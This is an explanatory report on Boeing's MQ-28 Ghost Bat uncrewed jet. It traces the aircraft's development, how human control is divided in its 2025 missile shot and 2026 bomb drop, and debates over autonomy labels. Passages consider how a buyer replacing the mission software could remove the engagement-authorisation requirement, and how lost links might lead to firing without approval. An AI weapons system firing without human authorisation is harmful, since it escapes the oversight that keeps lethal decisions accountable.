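# The Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat: autonomy, weapons tests and human control

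## 2019 to 2024: the aircraft, its purpose and its first flights

The Boeing MQ-28A Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet, about the size of a small fighter, that Boeing's Australian arm developed with the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) to fly alongside crewed aircraft. It first flew in February 2021. In December 2025 it shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile, and a year later it dropped its first bomb. Air forces now call this kind of aircraft a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). The Australian project used an older name, "loyal wingman", until 2022, after the pilot who flies beside a leader and protects them. Software does much of the flying and people give the orders. How control is divided between them, especially over the use of weapons, matters to governments negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, including Australia's.

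### More aircraft for each pilot

Boeing's case for the aircraft began with the need for greater numbers. Shane Arnott, who led the project, told World of Aviation in *Dawn Of Our Loyal Wingman* (2019) that warfare is "still fundamentally about mass", and he expected the threats in Australia's region to grow in both quality and quantity. A wingman gives one pilot more sensors, jamming equipment and potentially missiles, and the pilot can send it ahead into airspace too dangerous for a crew. Arnott called it "semi-attritable", meaning cheap enough for a commander to risk it where they would not risk a crewed fighter.

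Boeing's product page, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat*, advertises a tenth of the cost of a crewed platform but gives no price. *Beyond the Buzzwords*, an essay by Keirin Joyce on the RAAF's air power site, puts the engine alone at around US$1 million, and advanced sensors and missiles at hundreds of thousands of dollars each, if not millions. By comparison, the US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted a whole aircraft for under US$3 million when it commissioned a loyal wingman demonstrator from the drone maker Kratos in 2016. Joyce concludes that fielding such aircraft in large numbers will stay hard until those components cost less.

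### The airframe and its makers

The aircraft is 11.7 metres long with a 7.3-metre wingspan, flies at up to 40,000 feet and has a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometres), according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Boeing gives a top speed of Mach 0.9 and a maximum take-off weight of 12,000 pounds, about 5.4 tonnes. A single Williams FJ44, a commercial turbofan, powers it. The body has the slanted tails and aligned edges of a stealth aircraft, which it needs to fly with the F-35 without revealing the formation to radar.

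Its most unusual feature is the nose, which ground crews can remove and replace. *RAAF Loyal Wingman Roll Out* (McLaughlin, 2020) reported at the first prototype's roll-out that the nose was 2.5 metres long and held more than 1.5 cubic metres of equipment. An air force can therefore use the same aircraft for radar, camera or electronic warfare missions.

Boeing designs and assembles the Ghost Bat and develops the mission system. BAE Systems Australia supplies the vehicle management system, which is the software and computers that control the aircraft in the air. It also provides an independent flight termination system and parts of the ground control station. The RAAF supplied money, ranges and operators, and had a say in the design. More than 30 other companies contributed, among them RUAG Australia, which made the landing gear.

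### Automation, autonomy and the loop

BAE says its software lets the aircraft "fly autonomously". That claim is narrower than it sounds, and Joyce complains that people in the field use "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms. Joyce's essay takes its definitions from the Australian Association for Uncrewed Systems. Under these definitions, a person at a distance pilots or oversees a remotely controlled aircraft. One example is the MQ-9A Reaper, whose pilot makes decisions over a satellite link. An automated aircraft follows preset if-then rules, while an autonomous aircraft receives a goal and plans how to reach it.

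An aircraft can have a great deal of flight autonomy but almost no mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable and on course, and lets it take off and land without a pilot. Mission autonomy carries out an order such as "patrol here" or "intercept that target" by manoeuvring the aircraft and using its sensors and weapons.

Suppose a Ghost Bat is guarding an E-7A Wedgetail, the RAAF's crewed airborne radar and command aircraft, and an unknown jet appears 150 kilometres away. If the Ghost Bat is remotely controlled, an operator steers it towards the jet and points its radar. An automated Ghost Bat flies a fixed oval until the jet crosses a line set before take-off, then turns onto a scripted heading. An autonomous one is assigned to keep hostile aircraft away from the Wedgetail, and it decides whether to respond to the jet, which side to approach from and when to switch on its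 radar. Flight autonomy can hold the aircraft steady throughout, but choosing the intercept is a task for mission autonomy.

When the jet comes within missile range, what the Ghost Bat can do depends on its level of human control, which an observer could not tell from the flight path. With a human in the loop, the aircraft cannot fire until an operator sends an engagement authorisation, a command that permits it to use its weapon against a designated target. If the radio link fails before the command arrives, the aircraft does not fire. With a human on the loop, the aircraft can fire by itself while a supervisor watches and may stop it. If the link fails, the supervisor can no longer intervene, and whether the aircraft still fires depends on how the designers set the system up. With the human out of the loop, the aircraft selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene.

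Boeing and Joyce classify the Ghost Bat differently. Glen Ferguson, Boeing's programme director, described an "operator-in-the-loop" aircraft, which FlightGlobal took to mean that an operator makes the key decisions. Joyce calls it a "human-on-the-loop" system, but also says that it cannot yet make lethal decisions independently. Under the definitions above, an aircraft that cannot decide to kill has a human in the loop at the moment of firing. The two descriptions agree only if Joyce's label refers to flying and sensing, which software does under a person's supervision, and Boeing's refers to the key decisions. Neither label alone is therefore a reliable guide to who approves a shot.

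### Cloncurry and the "aircraft's brain"

Boeing tested its teaming software on small jets before the full-size aircraft flew. In July 2020 Boeing (2020) reported a flight at Tara, in outback Queensland, in which three jets took off by themselves, formed up, separated and landed, flying at up to 200 kilometres per hour. The state government supported the project, which aimed to develop vehicles that could carry out a "programmed mission" without operator input.

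The larger trial was later that year at a new test range at Cloncurry, in the north-west of the state. Boeing used stand-in jets 3.4 metres long, adding them one by one over ten days until five flew as a team, reaching 270 kilometres per hour. According to FlightGlobal, the five took off, flew several formations and landed autonomously, exchanging data over radio links. They were less than a third of the Ghost Bat's length and flew at well under a third of its top speed.

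Emily Hughes of Phantom Works International, part of Boeing's advanced development arm, said the tests showed the company's success in using AI algorithms to "teach" the aircraft's "brain" to understand "what is required of it" (Boeing, 2020). In its announcement of the results, Boeing did not describe the training, report how well the software performed or state how many times a person had to step in.

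A year earlier, in the World of Aviation interview, Arnott had distinguished deterministic AI, in which engineers supply the knowledge, from techniques such as machine learning, in which a system learns as it goes. Boeing used the learning techniques in simulation to shape and test deterministic behaviours against emergencies and threats, then loaded those behaviours onto the aircraft. It did this for safety, because engineers know what a deterministic aircraft will do under given conditions. Arnott thought Boeing might consider putting learning systems on board later, when people trusted them more.

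On that account, the learning happened on the ground and stopped before take-off. Arnott did not specify what form the resulting behaviours took. They could have been rules that engineers wrote and then refined against simulated opponents, or something closer to a trained network with fixed settings, which would also give the same output for the same input but would be much harder to inspect. If they were rules, they would count as automation under Joyce's definitions, however sophisticated the process of developing them. Either way, the Cloncurry tests are good evidence that five small jets could hold formation and share data, but weak evidence that anything on board "understood" a mission.

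In a separate project, closer to the decisions that matter in combat, Boeing worked with Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre, on machine learning for uncrewed aircraft in places where an enemy disrupts communications. In September 2020 Boeing (2020) reported flight tests in which an aircraft detected and classified targets, planned a route on board and coordinated with crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Boeing said that technology from Cloncurry would go into the loyal wingman, but it did not say this about the target-recognition technology when it announced those tests. The tests therefore do not establish what the Ghost Bat does.

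### From the mock-up to Block 2

The public first saw the aircraft as a full-scale model at the Avalon airshow, near Melbourne, on 27 February 2019. The Australian government contributed A$40 million, for which Boeing was to deliver three aircraft and their associated systems. Boeing paid for most of the development and called it its largest investment in an uncrewed aircraft outside the United States. Janes noted in *Boeing to partner with Australia on development of multimission unmanned aircraft system* (2019) that Boeing did not disclose the sum.

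The first prototype left the factory in May 2020. Boeing had planned to fly it that year, but bad weather and the pandemic delayed the flight by two months, Janes reported. On 27 February 2021, at the Woomera range in South Australia, the aircraft took off under its own power, flew a pre-determined route at different speeds and altitudes, and landed. A Boeing test pilot monitored it from a ground control station, according to Boeing (2021). The software followed a route that people had set, so the flight demonstrated flight autonomy but did not test mission autonomy.

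Within days the government promised another A$115 million for three more aircraft (Australian Department of Defence, *Loyal Wingman aircraft takes first flight*, 2021). A second prototype flew in early November 2021, around the time the first prototype initially raised its landing gear in flight. In March 2022 the aircraft was named the Ghost Bat, after an Australian native bat that hunts by sight and echolocation. The chief of the Air Force had picked the name from 733 entries in a staff competition (Australian Department of Defence, 2022).

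In May 2022, during an election campaign, the government pledged a much larger sum, A$454 million, for seven more aircraft. The pledge caused some confusion about the fleet's size. The Department of Defence clarified to Kadidal (*Australia to acquire 10 MQ-28A Ghost Bats*) that the RAAF would own ten aircraft and that the three early concept demonstrators did not belong to the Commonwealth.

By February 2024 Boeing had delivered eight Block 1 aircraft, the test prototypes. The fourth and fifth had begun flying, and Kadidal noted in *Australia funds three MQ-28A Block 2 aircraft, key systems* that the fifth had an infrared search and track sensor on its nose. The sensor finds other aircraft by their heat, without emitting radar signals that could reveal the MQ-28. On 9 February the Australian government committed A$399 million more and ordered three Block 2 aircraft, with an improved design.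 Block 2 later became the first operational version.

Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *More funding to fuel Ghost Bat* (2024) that most of that money would go into the technology that lets Ghost Bats work with one another and with crewed aircraft. By then the government had announced about A$1 billion in total spending. Breaking Defense (2025) lists eight Block 1 and three Block 2 aircraft ordered up to that point. That total of eleven differs from both the 2022 figure of ten and the thirteen that some had inferred by adding the demonstrators.

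### Handing the aircraft over

In June 2024 Wing Commander Phil Parsons of the RAAF became the first MQ-28 operator from outside Boeing. Operators mostly give the aircraft orders and watch it carry them out. In training, Parsons monitored it as it climbed, descended, changed speed or flew to a waypoint on command, according to Shephard Media's *First RAAF pilot completes Ghost Bat training*.

A typical mission, as Ferguson described it to FlightGlobal, has two handovers. A launch and recovery operator on the ground oversees the take-off, then passes control to the crew of a Wedgetail or of a fighter such as the F-35A or F/A-18 Super Hornet. That crew directs the aircraft during the mission, then returns control to the launch and recovery operator, who oversees the landing. The RAAF can also run the whole mission from the ground, with a mission execution operator in the same control station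 as the launch and recovery operator.

Under this arrangement, the people controlling the mission are close to the fight and have a radar picture of it, and they do not have to land the aircraft. It works only if the software needs little attention, because a fighter pilot already has an aircraft to fly. Arnott said in 2019 that crewed aircraft should need no new radio to control the wingman, which he described as "always tethered" to the crewed aircraft. In its publicity that year, Boeing also said the aircraft could "fly independently". The RAAF and Boeing later adopted the word "custodianship" for responsibility for a Ghost Bat in flight, which a named operator holds and passes to the next. Control from a crewed aircraft was still only planned in mid-2024, and a Wedgetail crew first did it in 2025.

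### How weapons came into a reconnaissance project

When Boeing (2019) unveiled the model, it listed the aircraft's roles as reconnaissance, surveillance and electronic warfare, and did not mention weapons. *Boeing unveils fighter jet-sized drone designed for Australia* (Cone, 2019) cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that the drone could also carry bombs. Boeing had already flown two uncrewed X-45A jets in the United States between 2002 and 2006, in a programme that ended with live weapons tests. During the programme, the two aircraft also determined between them which was better placed to attack a new threat.

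At the roll-out in May 2020, Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, the RAAF's head of capability, told reporters that the aircraft would take on air combat roles. McLaughlin understood this to include both air-to-air and air-to-surface weapons. The government's February 2024 announcement of the Block 2 order, *Albanese Government invests further $400 million in next generation loyal wingman drone* (Australian Department of Defence, 2024), included "performing combat roles" among the aircraft's uses.

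Five months later, *The Australian* newspaper reported that the government had dropped the idea of arming the Ghost Bat. According to *No weapons for the Ghost Bat as drone program shifts to recon* (Australian Aviation, 2024), the newspaper's source said a reconnaissance aircraft would face fewer hurdles because it would not need "rules of engagement", the orders that set out when a force may shoot.

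Ministers denied having made any such decision. Matt Thistlethwaite, the assistant defence minister, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Television Interview, Sky News* (2024) that "there's still the option to arm it". Conroy told Breaking Defense, in *Aussie defense industry minister says Ghost Bat could carry lethal loads* (2024), that reconnaissance came first and that the government was studying what weapons would involve. A Boeing source said the choice of payload was up to the RAAF and other customers. Together, these statements indicate that the aircraft's makers had kept room for weapons for at least four years, but that the government had not publicly committed to using it. The missile shot followed in December 2025, less than a year and a half later.

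The planned date for entering service slipped. In 2019 Arnott spoke of production by the mid-2020s, and Peter Dutton, then defence minister, said that the 2022 funding would bring the first Ghost Bats into service by 2024–25. By mid-2024 Australia had not announced an order for operational aircraft. Shephard Media reported in *Australia reimagines Ghost Bat as a proving platform and targets future versions* (2025) that by March 2025 the RAAF was treating the aircraft as a proving platform for later designs. That December the government ordered six more Block 2 aircraft and the first Block 3, a larger version. It set a 2028 date for an operational capability, at least three years later than Dutton's.

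## 2025: control from a Wedgetail and the first missile shot

In 2025 the RAAF and Boeing set out to show that the Ghost Bat could do part of a fighter's work under the command of a crewed aircraft. They began with a series of trials called Capability Demonstration 2025 and ended the year with a live missile firing.

### One operator and three aircraft

On 16 June 2025 Boeing and the Australian government announced that one operator aboard an airborne E-7A Wedgetail had taken control of two Ghost Bats in flight and sent them on a mission against "an airborne target". The operator also controlled a third Ghost Bat that existed only in software, according to Boeing (2025). The aircraft rehearsed flying ahead of the Wedgetail to protect it, since radar aircraft are valuable and vulnerable. Trevithick (2025) noted in *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* that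 uncrewed escorts would free crewed fighters for other missions.

Neither announcement described the target. The Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025) placed the trial at Woomera but gave no further detail. The Aviationist's *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail AEW&C Aircraft* (2025) reported that the target was simulated. Any attack the operator ordered was also simulated, because no Ghost Bat had yet fired a weapon. Kadidal's *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target* combined the two official statements, but neither statement supports the word "destroy".

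A simulated target is a track that a computer feeds into the aircraft's systems as if a sensor had detected something. Crews can use it to test whether a command reaches the right aircraft, whether that aircraft flies to a sensible position, and whether one person can keep up with three aircraft at once. They can repeat the run as often as they like, with more attackers than any range could launch. But the track includes only the noise and errors that programmers put into it. It cannot be used to test whether a real sensor would pick out a real aircraft, whether the crew would identify that aircraft correctly, or whether a missile would leave the pylon safely and hit.

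In a later American test in July 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the US Air Force's CCA prototypes, fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile for targets beyond visual range, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* lists the earlier stages: flights with an inert missile to check the aircraft's handling, then simulated trials of the data link between aircraft and weapon. Anduril told Breaking Defense that the firing was an "end-to-end" strike. It tested the release of a real missile, but because the target was digital, it could not test whether the missile would find and destroy an aircraft.

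Boeing's Australian arm worked with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and the US Air Force Research Laboratory to develop the software for the June trial. Ferguson called the trial a "critical first step" towards building partners' software and communications "natively" into the Wedgetail. That suggests the controls were still an addition to the Wedgetail's own mission system.

In September Boeing (2025) reported that it had completed the year's demonstrations four months early. By then the real aircraft had flown 150 hours, and digital versions had logged more than 20,000. Ferguson said the RAAF had asked for proof of the first four steps of air combat: finding an aircraft, fixing its position, tracking it and targeting it. Boeing needed a weapon for the remaining two steps, "engage and assess".

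### The missile shot of 8 December

The RAAF fired that weapon during Trial Kareela 25-4, which ran at Woomera from 17 November to 12 December, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). The target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet drone that the defence company QinetiQ launched from the ground. Armourers hung a single AMRAAM under the Ghost Bat's belly because the aircraft had no internal weapons bay. Sergeant James Howitt, who supported the loading team, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the Ghost Bat sits much lower than a Super Hornet, so the team had to develop new procedures for lifting the missile. The team also had no pilot in a cockpit to go through the checks with.

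On 8 December the Ghost Bat, a Wedgetail and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from separate places. Once the Ghost Bat was airborne, an operator in the Wedgetail took custodianship of it, which Boeing (2025) described as oversight of safety and the engagement. The Super Hornet joined the Ghost Bat in formation, then identified and tracked the Phoenix, and the targeting data went to all three aircraft. After the Ghost Bat adjusted its position, the Wedgetail operator authorised the engagement. The Ghost Bat then released the missile, which dropped clear before its motor lit and destroyed the target.

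Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the Air Force, gave reporters the same order of events. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* quotes him as saying that the target was handed to the Wedgetail, whose custodian "provided the command authorities" for the Ghost Bat to fire. According to the magazine, air forces generally expect the fighter or bomber flying with a CCA to control it. In this test the Wedgetail controlled the Ghost Bat, which left the Super Hornet's crew free to work on the target.

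At the Singapore Airshow in February 2026, Boeing disclosed how few orders the aircraft had needed. TWZ's *Boeing Details New MQ-28 Ghost Bat Features, Eyes Indo-Pacific Sales* lists four "major commands":

1. Take off.
2. Set up an orbit as a defensive patrol.
3. Leave the patrol and intercept the target.
4. Arm the missile and release it once within firing parameters.

Boeing said the Ghost Bat did everything else autonomously. FlightGlobal based its headline, *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*, on that count. However, the count covers only major orders to one aircraft and leaves out the people in the Super Hornet, who identified and tracked the target. Vasile's *Boeing Australia Details New Features for Ghost Bat* described the Wedgetail's crew as controlling the Ghost Bat throughout, but the Wedgetail operator took custodianship only after take-off. Someone else, presumably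 a launch and recovery operator on the ground, must have given the first command.

| Function | Who or what performed it | What Boeing and the RAAF left open |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | A person gave the order; the Ghost Bat flew it | Who gave the order |
| Patrol | A person gave the order, presumably the Wedgetail operator; the Ghost Bat flew the orbit | Who set the orbit's place and limits |
| Finding, identifying and tracking the target | The Super Hornet and its crew | Whether the Ghost Bat's own sensors contributed |
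| Committing to the intercept | A person, presumably the Wedgetail operator | How much the order specified |
| Flying the intercept | The Ghost Bat | Whether the target manoeuvred |
| Authorising the engagement | The Wedgetail operator | Whether the operator could withdraw the order |
| Choosing the moment of release | The Ghost Bat, within set parameters | Who set the parameters, and how long the aircraft waited |
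| Steering to the target | The missile | Which aircraft, if any, sent it updates in flight |

### Whose sensors found the target

The largest gap in the public account is whether the Ghost Bat could have identified and tracked the Phoenix with its own sensors. Neither Boeing nor the Australian military said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* found no sign in photographs of the infrared search and track sensor that some Ghost Bats carry on the nose. The aircraft did have a prominent radome, the cover for a radar, but this does not prove that a radar was inside or switched on.

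The Aviationist concluded that the Ghost Bat had probably served as an "off-board weapons release platform", relying on data from the two crewed aircraft, which fits Boeing's sequence of events. This role also limits what the shot demonstrated about protecting pilots, which Boeing gave as one of the benefits. A Ghost Bat can protect a crew by carrying the missile forward while they stay back, but on 8 December a Super Hornet flew in formation with it and tracked the target. If the fighter stayed close during the intercept, its crew would have faced much the same danger as if they had fired the missile themselves.

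Boeing may have shown more in private. Aviation Week's *Boeing Touts MQ-28 Maturity As CCA Market Develops* (2026) quotes Ferguson as saying that the company shows foreign customers "things that we can't show publicly". The lack of public evidence that the Ghost Bat can find its own targets is therefore only weak evidence that it cannot, but outsiders have no grounds for crediting it with the ability. The released video shows the launch but not the missile striking the drone.

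### Kızılelma and the claim to be first

Boeing claimed the first air-to-air engagement by an autonomous aircraft "with an AIM-120 missile". The type of missile matters to this claim because a Turkish aircraft had done much the same with a different missile about ten days earlier. Bayraktar Kızılelma, an uncrewed combat jet built by Baykar, hit a jet-powered target drone off the Black Sea coast near Sinop with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish radar-guided missile with a range of more than 65 kilometres. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* dates the shot to 29 November, while TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025) gives 28 November. The Australian Department of Defence was more careful than Boeing, calling the Ghost Bat "one of the first" CCAs to hit an aerial target with a live weapon.

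Baykar overstated Kızılelma's achievement. In a press release that appears in Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025), the company said no other uncrewed aircraft had fired an air-to-air missile. European Security & Defence (2025) points out that a US MQ-9 Reaper shot down a target drone over Nevada in November 2017 with a short-range heat-seeking missile. An earlier American drone, the Predator, fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25 before the MiG shot it down, according to TWZ. On the evidence available, Kızılelma was the first uncrewed aircraft to destroy an aerial target with a missile built for use beyond visual range.

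Baykar said that in the Turkish test, Kızılelma's own radar detected and tracked the target, which Boeing has not said of the Ghost Bat. If Baykar's description is right, Kızılelma did more of its own sensing than the Ghost Bat did. But five F-16 fighters took part, and TWZ warned that one of them could have supplied the targeting data. It was also unclear whether F-16 crews, people on the ground or both were controlling the drone. The extent of their control over the attack is much less clear than in the Australian test, where Boeing and Chappell both said the authority to fire was held aboard the Wedgetail.

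### What to call the engagement

In its announcement, Boeing credited the Ghost Bat with "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". Ferguson's own list of steps in the chain runs from finding a target to assessing the result. In December, a Super Hornet did the tracking on which the shot depended, so the three aircraft completed the chain as a team. Boeing's September announcement did not describe the Ghost Bat taking one real target through all the earlier steps, though the company could argue that the aircraft had proved those steps in the first half of the year.

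The software still did more than on the first flight in 2021, when it followed a route that people had set. To carry out the third command, it had to plot a course from a moving track and bring the aircraft to a firing position, which is mission autonomy. It is harder to judge whether this also meets Joyce's stricter test, which requires planning instead of following preset rules. Fixed equations can produce an intercept course from a target's position, speed and heading, and "release when within parameters" is an if-then rule. A target that turned away, jammed the radar or fired back would have required the software to choose between plans, but Boeing's account does not indicate that the Phoenix did any of these.

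Descriptions of the Ghost Bat's autonomy differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine and Joyce both called it "semi-autonomous". In June Jerad Hayes, chief engineer of Boeing's Phantom Works, had included it among "fully autonomous systems" in Boeing's *Advancing into the future* (2025), though he may have meant only that nobody steers it by hand. On the scale that Joyce uses, full autonomy is Level 5, at which a system determines its flight path, selects its target and attacks without human intervention. The Ghost Bat fell short of that level because it did not select the Phoenix as its target and did not fire until a person authorised it.

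Joyce's other label, "human-on-the-loop", suits the patrol and the intercept better than the missile shot, because the MQ-28 fired only when ordered to. "In the loop" describes the shot better, with two reservations.

The fourth command was conditional. The operator authorised the shot, and the software timed the release for when the aircraft was within firing parameters. Boeing's sequence puts the manoeuvring before the authorisation, which suggests a short wait. A two-second wait would hardly matter, but in two minutes another aircraft could cross the missile's path, and the operator would need a way to cancel the order. During any such wait the operator is at best "on the loop", able to stop the release but not required to approve it again.

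The second reservation is that one authorised shot shows only that the aircraft did not fire without approval. The evidence that it could not have fired without approval is Boeing's "operator-in-the-loop" label and Joyce's remark that it cannot yet make lethal decisions. Neither source explains what would prevent it from firing. Governments also disagree on whether this kind of approval gives a person meaningful control.

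### Joyce's case for the 2040s

Joyce thinks a fully autonomous combat aircraft that an air force could afford is "likely a challenge for the 2040s". He uses the self-driving car as a historical guide. It took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory in 1977 to Waymo's taxis in Arizona in 2020. Joyce also names obstacles particular to air forces. Air forces lag far behind commercial firms in software, data and machine learning, and their slow purchasing makes it hard to catch up. The parts are too expensive for an aircraft that commanders expect to lose. There is also no internationally agreed framework for reconciling the speed of a machine's decisions with moral accountability for killing.

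Self-driving cars are a poor guide to when autonomous combat aircraft will arrive. Combat aircraft don't have to avoid pedestrians, which makes their task easier, but they do have to survive being shot at, which makes it harder. The obstacles are a better argument, but only the first concerns what software can do, while the others concern price and legal permission. A government willing to pay more and less troubled by the law could field such a weapon well before the 2040s.

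The December shot gives some support to that view. Once a crewed aircraft had supplied an identified target, the Ghost Bat needed one order to intercept it and another to shoot. Removing the order to shoot would probably be technically easier than teaching the aircraft to identify a hostile jet reliably, which nobody has publicly shown it doing.

### Software from more than one supplier

Colin Miller, who heads Phantom Works, said after the shot that Boeing had built its mission autonomy on "open standards and government architectures". The best-known of these is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard owned by the US government. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that every compliant aircraft carries its own flight autonomy. Mission autonomy is a separate program, and any compliant one must be able to connect to the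 flight software through a standard interface. When an operator orders a take-off, the mission software passes the order to the flight software, which carries it out.

The standard lets an air force buy an aircraft from one company and its mission software from another. In February 2026 the US Air Force reported that a YFQ-44A had switched in flight from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's. A Shield AI employee said that fitting the company's software to a new type of aircraft takes only weeks. Without a common interface, engineers would have to adapt each program to each aircraft.

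Boeing's claim for the Ghost Bat is less specific. In June 2025 Hayes said the aircraft had been "maturing its architecture" to comply with government standards and allow testing of other companies' autonomy. Miller's statement in December sounded more definite, but Miller did not name A-GRA or mention any flight in which another supplier's software had controlled the Ghost Bat. The American aircraft has publicly demonstrated such a change of software in flight, while the public evidence for the Ghost Bat consists of Boeing's own statements.

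Interchangeable software also affects who decides the level of human control. According to TWZ, Ferguson said in Singapore that foreign buyers could "adapt their own autonomous behaviors" and add weapons with less involvement from Boeing than a crewed aircraft would require. A buyer who replaces the mission software could remove the requirement for an engagement authorisation if it is written into that software, but not if it is built into the flight software or the weapon's release circuits. Boeing's public accounts of the December shot do not show where the requirement is built in.

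## 2026: exercises abroad, the first bomb and the plan for service

In 2026 Boeing took a Ghost Bat across the Pacific, first to California and then to the Northern Mariana Islands, where American airmen worked with it. In California, the aircraft made three flights over the ocean from the US Navy's base at Point Mugu. Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (2026) described the flights as a demonstration of the aircraft's "maturity and export potential". Newdick's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Debuts In Large-Force Combat Exercise In The Pacific* (2026) reported that the same airframe, ATS-008, then joined Valiant Shield, a US-led exercise held every two years.

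### Valiant Shield

From 21 June to 1 July, the Ghost Bat operated from Rota, a small island near Guam, while forces from the United States, Australia, Japan, Canada and New Zealand trained across the region. The US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, activated a year earlier to develop tactics for CCAs, led the work with the aircraft. Australia sent observers.

Boeing said in a press release that the Ghost Bat took part in Valiant Shield 2026 "alongside" F-35A, F-35B and F-15EX fighters (Joint Forces News, *Boeing MQ-28 Participates in VALIANT SHIELD 2026*, 2026). The same list includes radar and reconnaissance aircraft, so "alongside" may mean only that they were all in the exercise. Photographs do show the Ghost Bat flying with the F-15EX over the Philippine Sea. The US Air Force did not specify what the two aircraft were doing (Kadidal, *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX*,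 2026).

The F-15EX has a second seat, whose occupant could direct drones while the pilot flies. But according to The Aviationist (2026), it was unclear whether the crew had controlled the Ghost Bat. Newdick (2026) wrote in *F-15EX And Ghost Bat Team Up Over Pacific During Valiant Shield* that the two aircraft might have flown in formation only for a "photo op".

The little evidence available suggests that the MQ-28 was controlled from the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel White, who commanded a unit supporting the base, said that without electricity "the ground control unit wouldn't be functional". In *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*, Tran (2026) also quotes White as mentioning "MQ-28 operators", without saying whether they worked for Boeing or the Air Force.

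Before the exercise, the Air Force promised in Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026) that a human would stay "in the loop for all critical decisions", but it did not define a critical decision. The plan included defensive and offensive missions against enemy aircraft, but whether the Ghost Bat practised any attacks is not public. Valiant Shield therefore adds little to what outsiders know about control over the aircraft's weapons.

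It tested supply more fully. According to Tran, the Experimental Operations Unit wanted to learn what it takes to deploy and sustain such aircraft in places with few facilities. The US Air Force plans to scatter its aircraft among small Pacific airfields in a war with China, so that missiles cannot destroy them all at one base. On 28 June the Ghost Bat took part in a trial of a forward arming and refuelling point, where aircraft rearm and refuel close to the fighting. The Ghost Bat was probably standing in for the Air Force's own CCAs, according to The Aviationist. The unit had already flown one of those CCAs, Anduril's YFQ-44A, from a simulated forward base in California in April, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

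White's remark about electricity also matters for human control. An operator on an island can approve a shot only while the generators and radio links work, and an enemy would try to destroy both. The more an air force scatters its Ghost Bats, the more often it may have to choose between leaving an aircraft unable to fire and letting it fire without approval.

### The bomb at Point Mugu

On 1 December 2026 Boeing announced that a Ghost Bat had released its first air-to-ground weapon, a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb, over the Point Mugu range. The 250-pound (113-kilogram) glide bomb steers itself to a set of coordinates using satellite and inertial navigation. The Ghost Bat carried it on the same belly pylon that had held the AMRAAM a year earlier.

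Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reproduces Boeing's account, in which the aircraft took off and flew autonomously, then manoeuvred to a release position at long range from the target while reducing its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground control station authorised the engagement, and the aircraft released the bomb against "a designated ground target". Newdick and Rogoway (2026) reported in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* that the aircraft then landed itself. A Super Hornet accompanied it on departure as a safety precaution.

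The route is the most interesting part of this for mission autonomy. Dropping the bomb from further away keeps the aircraft further from air defences but limits which targets the bomb can reach. Boeing did not say whether the software weighed those considerations in flight, which would be planning in something like Joyce's sense, or followed a route that engineers had worked out before take-off using threat positions they had loaded. Boeing also did not describe the threats.

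A company employee on the ground authorised the bomb drop, whereas an operator aboard a military aircraft had given the authorisation in the missile test. This does not affect whether the software waits for permission, but it makes the bomb drop a poorer rehearsal for combat, where whoever gives permission would need military authority and an up-to-date picture of the fighting. The word "designated" suggests that somebody had chosen the target in advance. The video shows an infrared search and track sensor on the Ghost Bat's nose, but Boeing did not claim that it found the target by itself.

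Boeing's video also shows technicians loading an inert bomb, which can be used to test release, guidance and accuracy. Boeing did not say how close the bomb landed to its target. Newdick and Rogoway noted that the company also withheld the type of target and the conditions of release.

The date of the test is unknown too. D'Urso (2026), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Releases GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb for the First Time*, notes that Boeing again mentioned three flights at Point Mugu, the number it had announced in May. The drop could have been on one of those flights or on a later one. Boeing's photograph of the release has "110426" in its file name. If that is a date, it is 11 April in Australian format or 4 November in American format.

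Another aircraft of this kind, the Kratos XQ-58 Valkyrie, released a weapon for use against ground targets before the Ghost Bat did, according to Newdick and Rogoway. It dropped a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it attacks.

### Why a ground target is harder

In the missile test, the people running the trial had launched the target themselves into closed airspace, so they knew that it was an uncrewed drone and that nothing else should be near it. Targets are harder to identify in combat, even in the air. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. Ground targets can be harder still to identify. An airliner normally broadcasts an identity code and keeps to a known route, but a lorry carrying ammunition may look the same as one carrying food, and neither broadcasts anything.

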